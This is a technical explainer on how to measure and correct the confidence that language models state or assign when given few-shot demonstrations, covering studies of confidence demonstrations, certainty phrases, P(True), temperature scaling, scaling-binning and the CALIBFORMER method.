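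- **The model may write only numbers it has seen.** The fine-tuned GPT-3 seemed to use a percentage only if that exact percentage had appeared in its training examples. If the same is true of demonstrations, a model that has seen only 90% and 95% will not write 40%.

### Three demonstrations in newer models

Newer models have had extensive training in following instructions, so they might need fewer examples. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) tested three demonstrations on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Results were better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and worse on TriviaQA.

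The study scores a different quantity from the one used so far. The model sees only the question and states how likely it is to answer correctly. The researchers then sample 100 answers and compare the stated confidence with the share that are right:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - \mu_i)^2$$

Here s_i is the confidence stated for question i, μ_i is the model's accuracy over the 100 answers, and N is the number of questions. If a model gets a question right 60 times out of 100, a confidence of 0.60 scores a perfect 0. The ordinary Brier score for the same confidence would average 0.24, because it compares the confidence with each answer, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Scores in this study are therefore not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

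| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Olmo | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.027 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.192 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-oss | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.158 |

The last column is the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy on the dataset as its confidence for every question. This score equals V, the variance of accuracy between questions. The paper does not list V, but it does list the average accuracy, a, and the expected score of a random confidence. The latter equals 1/3 − a + a² + V, so V can be calculated from the two.

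On GSM8K, the demonstrations improved scores by 4% to 6%. All three models answer 93% to 96% of these problems correctly, so stating the same high confidence every time already scores well. With three demonstrations, Olmo and Qwen still scored slightly worse than that constant confidence would. Their improvement could come entirely from a better overall level of confidence, with no gain in telling hard problems from easy ones.

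TriviaQA is a harder test because the models' average accuracy was 49% to 65%, and their ECE without demonstrations was between 0.17 and 0.32. Three demonstrations made every score 1% to 11% worse. Olmo's score became worse than the score for random confidence (0.2745).

Much of the error on TriviaQA came from the overall level of the stated confidences. The researchers fitted isotonic regression, which maps each stated confidence to the accuracy measured on labeled questions without reversing the order of the confidences. This reduced the zero-shot scores to 0.184 for Olmo, 0.166 for Qwen and 0.081 for gpt-oss. A correction fitted on thousands of labeled questions could thus remove much of the error that remained with three demonstrations.

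In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state, as a percentage, how confident it was that it could answer a question. They hoped demonstrations would help the model on unfamiliar tasks, but their early experiments also showed no major gains.

Neither result rules out that larger sets of demonstrations would help. Three demonstrations can show at most three levels of confidence, and GPT-3 needed about 25 before its calibration improved. The results may also differ when the model states its confidence after an answer, because it can then use the answer as evidence.

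### Demonstrations that are always confident

Many prompts unintentionally show only confident answers. People tend to choose clear examples, write down the correct answers, and leave out hedges and "I don't know". If they include confidence levels, they often give every example a high one.

More demonstrations can make this problem worse. Consider an ideal learner that starts with a uniform prior over the share of answers given with 95% confidence. After k demonstrations that all state 95%, the probability it assigns to the next one also stating 95% is (k + 1)/(k + 2). That is 83% after four demonstrations, 94% after 16 and 98% after 50. A longer prompt might therefore improve the answers while making the stated confidence less informative.

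The damage also depends on how completely the model copies the confidence in the demonstrations. Suppose the model in the earlier example would otherwise write 90% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. If always-confident demonstrations move each number halfway to 95%, it writes 92.5% and 62.5%. ECE rises from 0 to 0.175, but AUROC stays at 0.81 because the easy questions still get higher confidence. A correction fitted on labeled questions could undo the rise in ECE. If the model instead writes 95% every time, a correction can fix only its average confidence.

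If every demonstration states 95% confidence, a model whose stated confidence is usually high already, like the ones Shen tested, would hardly change its level of confidence, but it could lose the little variation it has. Such a set is reasonable only if the model is right about 95% of the time and the user doesn't need the stated confidence to find the mistakes.

Demonstrations with no stated confidence can have a related effect if none of them declines to answer. In the GPT-3.5 test described earlier, demonstrations from the same news source nearly eliminated refusals without raising overall accuracy, so accuracy on the questions the model attempted fell from about 87% to 73%. Someone who treated an answer as a sign of confidence would have been misled much more often with the demonstrations. But the machine-learning demonstrations did not reduce refusals, so demonstrations that all give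 answers don't always have this effect.

Adding "I don't know" to some demonstrations should help if the model can't answer the questions in those demonstrations. Too many such examples can make the model decline questions it could answer. In a test by Si and colleagues, GPT-3 saw only unanswerable questions in its demonstrations and then failed most of the answerable ones. If the model can't answer about a fifth of the real questions, a sensible starting point is to use "I don't know" in about a fifth of the demonstrations.

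Demonstrations that always state high confidence may also affect token-level confidence. The model's own stated confidence comes after its answer and can't change the answer's probability, but the numbers in the demonstrations come before the answer and can. Kim and Kang's results show how much the text before an answer can matter, so a user who relies on token-level confidence should measure it again after adding stated confidence to the prompt.

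### Phrases of certainty, with and without demonstrations

A prompt can also express confidence with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's". Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that phrases of certainty lowered accuracy in zero-shot prompts. They added 50 phrases to the end of factual questions and let the model complete the answer. For GPT-3, average accuracy was 40% after phrases of certainty and 47% after hedges.

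On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with the plain question. Most of the gap between certainty and hedging came from verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, such as "realize" in "We realize it's". The gap was smaller for GPT-4, which was right 79.3% of the time after emphatic phrases such as "Undoubtedly it's" and 82.2% after hedges.

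Percentages in the prompt did not predict accuracy either. When prompted with "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. Raising the stated percentage from 90% to 100% lowered the probability of the correct answer in 21 of 28 comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a large collection of training text. In its question-and-answer forums, phrases such as "I'm sure" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times per million in answers. Such a phrase may therefore make the next words less likely to resemble a good answer.

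In all of this, the user puts the phrase directly before the model's answer. An appendix to the paper describes an experiment in which the model could add a phrase after its own answer. The prompt contained about 50 demonstrations, all with correct answers. In one version, a phrase of certainty followed the answers to which GPT-3 gave a probability above 0.5, and nothing followed the rest. In the other, a hedge followed the answers with a probability below 0.5. The model then answered 100 TriviaQA questions.

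| Phrase in the demonstrations | Accuracy when the model added it (%) | Accuracy when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 73.8 | 82.9 |
| Certainty | 79.9 | 78.9 |

GPT-3's answers were more likely to be wrong when it hedged, but its phrases of certainty gave almost no information about correctness. Its token probabilities were more concentrated when it added a phrase of certainty (entropy of 0.461) than when it did not (0.617). Even so, the overall match between phrases and probabilities was poor. The best hedge had an F1 score of 0.56 and the best phrase of certainty had 0.53, compared with 0.45 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect match.

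In this experiment, the position of a phrase of certainty or a hedge affected accuracy more than its meaning did. Neither kind of phrase lowered accuracy when it came after the answer. Accuracy was 79.2% with certainty, 80.0% with hedges and 78.0% with no such phrase. When the phrase came before the answer, accuracy fell to 67.4% with certainty and 59.2% with hedges, so hedges did more harm, the reverse of the zero-shot result.

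The experiment suggests that examples of doubt are more useful than examples of certainty, at least for GPT-3. It doesn't show what happens when every demonstration expresses certainty, because about half of them had no phrase about confidence.

### P(True) and the share of "True" answers

Demonstrations for P(True) contain a question, a proposed answer and the verdict "True" or "False". The share of "True" verdicts implies a level of confidence, although the demonstrations don't state one.

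Kadavath and colleagues found that demonstrations improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC on trivia, missing-word questions, arithmetic, math problems and programming. They compared 20 demonstrations with a fixed prompt of six examples, three "True" and three "False". They also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Twenty demonstrations combined with these samples gave the best Brier score on every task. On math problems and programming, however, the model seemed better at picking out correct answers with the fixed prompt, possibly because answers to those tasks are long.

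The 20 demonstrations were random items from the test itself. If their proposed answers were typical of the model's own, the share of "True" verdicts would have been close to the model's accuracy on the task. The prompt would then have shown the model almost exactly how confident to be on average, which would explain why calibration improved more than AUROC. As an extreme case, the smaller models got nearly every programming and math question wrong, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that these models were well calibrated only because they made trivial predictions.

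A user whose demonstrations have a different share of "True" verdicts may not be so lucky. Suppose a proposed answer has features that are twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones. For an ideal learner that takes the share of right answers, r, from the demonstrations,

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{2r}{2r + (1-r)}.$$

| Share of "True" in the demonstrations | P(True) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 |
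| 50% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

If the model is right on 60% of the test questions, the correct value is 0.75. A balanced prompt makes this learner underconfident, and a prompt with 90% "True" makes it overconfident. Neither prompt changes how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. If every verdict in the prompt is "True", the learner gives every answer a probability of 1 and AUROC drops to 0.5, as it does when a model copies a confidence of 95% every time. Real models may react less strongly, as they do to unbalanced labels.

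People who reuse their ordinary demonstrations for P(True) can easily end up with this last prompt, because all the answers in those demonstrations are correct. They can get "False" examples by running the model on labeled questions and keeping some of its real mistakes, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Kadavath and colleagues found that even large models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models.

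### A record of earlier confidence statements

Another way to convey the right level of confidence is to show the model how its earlier confidence statements turned out. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models played a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. For each question, the model gave an answer and a confidence, then received a score. Raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% increased the reward for a right answer from 55 points to 60 and the penalty for a wrong one from 87 to 187.

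The researchers put a record of the game at the start of every later prompt. For each round, it lists the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score. It also gives the running accuracy and average confidence, with a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The record leaves out the text of the questions, so the model can learn from it only that its confidence is generally too high or too low, not which kinds of question it should be less sure about.

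The full method also asks the model to reason step by step. The table gives averages over four models and three datasets (TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions).

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Game record only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
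| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The full method cut ECE by 58%, and reasoning alone produced about four-fifths of that reduction, largely because it raised accuracy. The record lowered ECE by 0.032 without reasoning and by 0.036 with it. AUROC fell slightly when the researchers added the record to the reasoning prompt. This is consistent with the record correcting the level of confidence without providing information about individual questions.

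The record was most useful on TriviaQA, where adding it to the reasoning prompt cut ECE from 0.153 to 0.075 for Gemma-3-27B and from 0.156 to 0.093 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. But it did not always lower confidence enough. On GSM8K without reasoning, LLaMA-3.1-8B was right only 12% of the time with the record, and its ECE was still 0.770. At that accuracy, most of the error must be overconfidence. The record can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. In the same setting, it raised gpt-oss-20B's ECE from 0.011 to 0.049.

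The models may have responded to the verdicts more than to the scores. Fang and colleagues also tried a linear scoring rule, which adds c − 1/4 for a right answer at confidence c and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They mistakenly describe it as strictly proper, meaning that honest confidence gives the best expected score. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 1/4), which is highest at maximum confidence whenever q is above 0.5, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Average ECE was nevertheless only 0.011 worse than with the original rule, so a shorter record of accuracy, average confidence and verdicts might work about as well.

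Varying the number of rounds between 10 and 100 had no consistent effect. Ten rounds gave LLaMA-3.1-8B its lowest ECE on both datasets in that test, while Gemma-3-27B did better on GSM8K with 50 or 100. For a user with few labeled questions, ten rounds are enough for a first try. Unlike the plain prompt, the record prompt also includes instructions to report confidence honestly and to adjust it in light of the feedback, which may account for some of the benefit.

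### Writing and testing demonstrations with confidence

For someone with about 300 labeled questions, the results above suggest this procedure:

1. **Measure how often the model is right.** Set aside 100 questions for demonstrations and sample ten answers to each. Ten answers give a rough figure for one question, with a standard error of up to 16 points, so average over questions of the same type.
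2. **Choose 25 to 50 demonstrations that cover the whole range.** Use the model's own answers, including wrong ones, and write the measured accuracy for that type of question as the confidence. Keep easy and hard questions in about the same proportions as in real use, so that the average level is right too.
3. **Ask for confidence in a second prompt.** The first prompt gets the answer, with ordinary correct demonstrations. The second contains the confidence demonstrations, the test question and the proposed answer. This way the wrong answers in the demonstrations can't affect the model's own answer.
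4. **Change the order for each question.** If the prompt has to stay fixed, try several orders with different confidences at the end.
5. **Compare several sets on the other 200 questions.** Keep the test answers fixed. Include a prompt that only describes the format, a set with 95% everywhere, the varied set, and the varied set with its confidences shuffled among the demonstrations.

The shuffled set has the same numbers as the varied one but no connection between confidence and question. Suppose a model is right on 70% of the test questions and gives these results (the figures are invented):

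| Confidence demonstrations | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, format described | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 95% everywhere | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Varied | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Varied, then shuffled | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Both varied sets bring mean confidence close to accuracy, but only the unshuffled one improves AUROC, so the model has learned something about which questions it is more likely to get wrong. If the two AUROCs were about equal, the model would have learned only how confident to be on average, and a single fitted correction might work as well with a shorter prompt. With 200 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between them needs a bootstrap interval.

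It also helps to count how many different numbers the model writes and how often it repeats the number in the last demonstration. A model that repeats that number far more often than the number appears in the set is probably copying it.

When only a few labeled questions are available, it is safer to describe the format in words and leave confidence out of the demonstrations. The effects of using three demonstrations were too small and inconsistent to justify the risk that the model will fixate on one confidence value.

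## Using the demonstrations to correct confidence

A prompt with labeled demonstrations contains a small test of the model's confidence. A single pass over the prompt can give the model's prediction for each demonstration, based on the ones before it. Comparing these predictions with the labels shows whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.95 but got only 16 of 20 right, it is probably overconfident about the test question too. Dhar and colleagues call the demonstrations a "latent validation set" because they can replace the separate labeled questions that people normally use to correct a model's probabilities.

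### Fitting a temperature

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks as the simplest method and often the most effective. It raises each label's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(y_j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that adjusting the probabilities this way is equivalent to dividing the logits by T, so a user needs only the label probabilities. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does too.

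To fit T, the user looks for the value that gives the demonstrations' labels the highest log likelihood. In the example, a two-label task, the model gave 0.95 to the correct label 16 times and 0.05 to it four times. If scaling changes the confidence from 0.95 to c, the total log likelihood is 16 ln c + 4 ln(1 − c), which is highest at c = 16/20 = 0.80. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. With two labels, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by T, so

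$$T = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 4} = \frac{2.944}{1.386} \approx 2.12.$$

A test answer with a confidence of 0.95 now gets 0.80, and one with 0.99 gets 0.90.

Now suppose that four of the 16 demonstrations the model got right have wrong labels. If its predictions stay the same, it appears to be right on only 12 of 20. The fitted temperature becomes ln 19 / ln 1.5, or about 7.3, and the corrected confidence is 0.60. The model's real accuracy is still 80%, so the correction has made the error larger, from 15 points of overconfidence to 20 points of underconfidence.

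This is the worst case for four wrong labels, because all four fall on correct predictions. If each label instead has a 20% chance of being wrong, some wrong labels will match wrong predictions, so the expected share of matches is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This gives a temperature of about 3.9 and a confidence of 0.68. A user who knows the label error rate can convert 0.68 back to 0.80 with the formula given earlier for faulty test labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* describes a version of temperature scaling that makes this kind of adjustment while choosing T. *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) reports that ordinary temperature scaling, which makes no such adjustment, failed to find the best temperature when even a few labels were wrong.

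Wrong labels in a prompt also affect the predictions. When 30% of the labels are flipped, the ideal learner described earlier gives a confidence of 0.70 and matches the faulty labels 70% of the time. Its fitted temperature would therefore be 1, so the correction would leave it underconfident.

### Two studies of temperature scaling

Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling did little to improve calibration in in-context learning. They tested the base model LLaMA-2-7B with k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations. They fitted the temperature on each task's training set, rather than on the demonstrations in the prompt, in three ways: one temperature fitted on zero-shot prompts and used for every k, a separate temperature for each k, and a separate temperature for each fixed prompt. The table gives ECE averaged over the six values of k.

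| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature from zero-shot | Temperature for each k | Temperature for each prompt | Scaling-binning for each k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| CB | 0.209 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.098 |
| RTE | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| AG News | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.009 |

These averages are recalculated from the results at each k because several of the paper's averages do not match those results. For example, the paper lists 0.139 instead of 0.082 for a separate temperature at each k on SST-2.

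The last column shows a different correction, scaling-binning, which comes from Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. It has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth function that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence.
2. Divide the corrected confidences into bins that hold equal numbers of answers.
3. Replace each corrected confidence with the average for its bin.

Scaling-binning cut average ECE on SST-2 from 0.099 to 0.010, and on AG News from 0.091 to 0.009. It was less effective on CB and RTE, where ECE stayed near 0.10. On RTE, temperature scaling fitted to each prompt did slightly better.

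The large improvements probably come mainly from the smooth function rather than from binning. Replacing the confidences in a bin with their average leaves the average unchanged, so a bin that is overconfident by ten points after step 1 will still be overconfident by ten points after step 3. For the smooth function, Kumar and colleagues use Platt scaling, which with two labels multiplies the log odds by one fitted number and adds another. The added number can correct a bias toward one label, which a temperature can't do.

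In the earlier example of a prompt with one positive demonstration, accuracy was 80% for both labels, but confidence was 0.92 in "Positive" answers and 0.57 in "Negative" ones. The positive answers need a temperature of about 1.8 and the negative ones about 0.2, so no single temperature corrects both. Subtracting a constant from the log odds of "Positive" corrects both exactly. It is unclear whether such a shift accounts for the results on LLaMA-2-7B, because Zhang and colleagues describe their fitted function as a single multiplier.

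Binning makes calibration error easier to measure. Temperature scaling can produce any confidence between 0 and 1, so a single ECE bin can contain many different confidences, whose errors can cancel. On ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, Kumar and colleagues estimated a scaled model's calibration error at about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but found that it was at least twice that. Scaling-binning produces only a few distinct confidences, so less error is hidden this way. But it gives all answers in a bin the same confidence, which can worsen the Brier score. Zhang and colleagues don't report Brier scores or AUROC after either correction.

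Dhar and colleagues got much better results from temperature scaling. They fitted a new temperature for each prompt using only its demonstrations, which reduced average ECE for Phi-4-mini-instruct from 25.7% to 9.1%. They tried two ways of getting the predictions for the fit. One predicted each demonstration from those before it, as in the example above. The other predicted each demonstration from the same number of others, about half of the set, so that early predictions did not rely on fewer examples than later ones. Both gave the same average ECE.

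The amount of labeled data does not explain the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues had whole training sets and Dhar and colleagues had only what was in the prompt. Two other differences are more likely explanations:

- **How miscalibrated the model was.** Phi-4-mini was strongly overconfident on all eight tasks, and a single temperature works well when the errors all go in the same direction. Qwen3.5-9B started with an average ECE of 10.2%, much closer to LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 7.3%. That is a cut of 28%, compared with 23% for LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2 with a temperature for each prompt.
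- **Whether prompts shared a temperature.** In the LLaMA-2-7B results, fitting a temperature to each prompt did at least as well as the other two ways on every task. Different demonstrations evidently call for different corrections, and Dhar and colleagues always fitted one prompt at a time.

The studies also used different tasks and different versions of ECE, and one tested a base model while the other tested post-trained models. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences. The results suggest that temperature scaling is worth trying when a model is clearly overconfident, with a separate temperature for each prompt.

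### How CALIBFORMER works

Fitting a temperature treats every new prompt as if nothing were known about how language models behave. CALIBFORMER, the method that Dhar and colleagues propose, instead learns from many other tasks how a model's record on its demonstrations relates to its next answer. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 0.6 million parameters. It never reads the text of the prompt. For each demonstration, and then for the test question, its input is five numbers:

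1. the probability of the model's top label;
2. the probability of its second choice;
3. whether its previous prediction was right (1) or wrong (0);
4. the probability it gave to the previous demonstration's correct label;
5. the square of one minus that probability.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Positive" for the current review, and assigned only 0.10 to the correct label for the previous review. The five numbers are then 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0.10 and 0.81. The first position has no previous prediction, so its last three numbers take neutral values. CALIBFORMER uses the whole sequence to estimate the probability that the model's answer to the test question is right.

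Dhar and colleagues trained CALIBFORMER on predictions from three language models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) on ten classification datasets. For each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they generated 5,000 sequences of 20 demonstrations and a test question. At each position from the sixth on, the training rewarded CALIBFORMER for correctly estimating the chance that the language model was right. Ignoring the first five positions forced CALIBFORMER to rely on the language model's record in the prompt instead of on general assumptions.

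The three training models were mostly overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers also created artificial cases. In some sequences, they randomly lowered the confidences. In others, they flattened the model's probabilities, either slightly or strongly, and replaced the true labels with labels drawn from the flattened probabilities. Strong flattening imitates a severely overconfident model, while slight flattening imitates a nearly calibrated one and so teaches CALIBFORMER when to change confidences only a little.

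CALIBFORMER outputs a single confidence, but some users need a probability for every label. To get these, Dhar and colleagues search for the temperature at which the top label's probability equals CALIBFORMER's output. For example, if a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and CALIBFORMER outputs 0.70, the temperature is about 1.94 and the new probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Temperature scaling can't change which label the model chooses. On a two-label task, an output of 0.30 implies that the other label is probably correct, but scaling can't lower the top label's probability below 0.50.

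### Results on new models and tasks

None of the four test models or eight test tasks appeared in the training data. The table gives averages over all eight tasks for every model except Gemini, whose averages cover four of them, with randomly chosen demonstrations. The temperatures come from predicting each demonstration from the ones before it. The Brier scores sum over all labels.

| Model | ECE (%), uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CALIBFORMER | Brier, uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CALIBFORMER |
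|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 0.646 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.356 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.298 |

CALIBFORMER had the lowest average ECE and Brier score for every model. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for Gemini and Qwen but worsened their Brier scores, so someone who looked only at ECE would have thought it helped.

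Chance is the likely cause. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence, its corrected confidence equals its accuracy on the demonstrations. This differs from 0.80 by an average of seven points with 20 demonstrations and nearly ten points with ten. For a very overconfident model, the correction is still a large improvement. For a model whose confidence was already close to 0.80, it mostly adds noise, giving different confidences to answers that should have the same one. CALIBFORMER is probably less affected because it learned in training which corrections are plausible, so it can discount a short run of lucky or unlucky predictions.

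The training seems to matter more than the transformer architecture. Averaged over the three open models, CALIBFORMER had an ECE of 5.4%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, had an ECE of 5.7% using the same kinds of numbers averaged over the demonstrations. A version of CALIBFORMER that received only the model's confidence and whether its predictions were right had an ECE of 5.5%. Training it to output a temperature instead of a confidence raised ECE to 7.5%.

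Other ways of using the demonstrations did less for calibration:

- **Averaging over orders.** Running the prompt with its demonstrations in five random orders and averaging the predictions reduced Phi-4-mini's ECE only to 21.4%, at five times the cost. It did raise accuracy slightly, from 59.0% to 59.8%.
- **Estimating label bias.** Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, remove one demonstration at a time, record the probabilities the model gives its labels, and average them to estimate its bias. They designed the method to improve predictions, and it can do so, but this is the correction that raised Phi-4-mini's ECE to 27.8%. It also lowered accuracy to 56.2%.
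- **Measuring surprise.** Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, compute how improbable the model found each demonstration's label and train a small network to adjust the label probabilities accordingly. With three demonstrations, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 74.1% to 78.7%. They don't report calibration error, and the network needs new training for each model and task.

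More demonstrations make the corrections more reliable. Uncorrected ECE improves only mildly as k grows, but Dhar and colleagues found that all the correction methods they plotted for Phi-4-mini improved on average. For CALIBFORMER, average ECE over the three open models was 6.0% with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 5.4% with 5 to 15. A longer prompt may be worth using even after accuracy has leveled off, if the user corrects the confidence.

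CALIBFORMER can slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. For Qwen3.5-9B on Amazon Counterfactual, it raised ECE from 4.9% to 5.4% with random demonstrations and from 4.3% to 6.3% with ones similar to each question. On MedQA with similar demonstrations, ECE rose from 4.4% to 5.6%. Temperature scaling raised ECE more in all three cases. A user usually can't tell in advance whether a model is well calibrated on a new task, so Dhar and colleagues consider CALIBFORMER a safe default. The increases are small enough to support this view for classification.

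### When the correction is unreliable

With only a few demonstrations, the fitted temperature can be extreme. If the model gets every one right, the log likelihood keeps improving as T approaches 0, and the corrected confidence goes to 1. A model with 80% accuracy has about an 11% chance of getting 10 out of 10. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping T at or above 1, so that the correction never raises confidence, or smoothing the counts. For instance, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer would turn 10 out of 10 into 11 out of 12 and cap the confidence at about 0.92 in the constant-confidence example.

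Results from outside in-context learning also suggest caution when fitting a correction to few examples. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) chose temperatures that minimized ECE on 20 labeled questions from particular mixtures of subjects or text types, although ECE is very noisy in such a small sample. For Google's PaLM2-Large, which was already fairly well calibrated, as Qwen3.5-9B was, this worsened ECE from 0.063 to 0.079 on academic multiple-choice questions and from 0.059 to 0.094 on language inference. Learning from other data worked better, as it did with CALIBFORMER. A separate model trained to predict the correction from 20 unlabeled questions lowered ECE to 0.053 and 0.045.

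Scaling-binning needs far more data than a prompt usually contains. Kumar and colleagues split their data into three parts, one for each step, so with 20 demonstrations and ten bins, each part would have less than one example per bin. Someone who has at least 100 separate labeled questions should use them for the correction, with the same prompt as in real use. At 80% accuracy, 100 questions reduce the average error due to chance in the constant-confidence example to about three percentage points.

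The demonstrations also have to resemble the test questions. In the earlier example with film and hotel reviews, a temperature fitted to film reviews would leave the model overconfident on hotel reviews. Even a varied set can hide poor calibration on individual subjects. In one combination of five subjects, Li, Khandelwal and Guu measured an ECE of only 0.02 because overconfidence in some subjects canceled underconfidence in others, but the error on virology alone was 250% higher. Dhar and colleagues always took demonstrations from the same dataset as the test questions, so their results don't show how well CALIBFORMER works when the two differ.

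Open-ended answers are another obstacle. CALIBFORMER requires a fixed list of labels and predictions that are clearly right or wrong, and summaries and explanations meet neither requirement. Temperature scaling can still work for free-form answers to factual questions. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a temperature for each model and dataset on held-out questions, with four or ten fixed demonstrations in the prompt. But the demonstrations only encourage short answers, and the labeled data for the correction comes from the held-out questions.

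All of these corrections use token probabilities. Some providers supply them only for the model's output, not for the prompt, so the user needs an extra call for each demonstration. If a provider supplies none, the user has to estimate them from repeated answers. Dhar and colleagues simulated this with 20 samples per prediction and found that CALIBFORMER was more robust than temperature scaling, which overcorrects when the correct label rarely or never appears among the samples. For a prompt with 20 demonstrations, this method requires 400 samples for the demonstrations and 20 for each test question. If the prompt is fixed, the 400 samples are drawn only once, but a user who picks new demonstrations for each question has to draw them every time.
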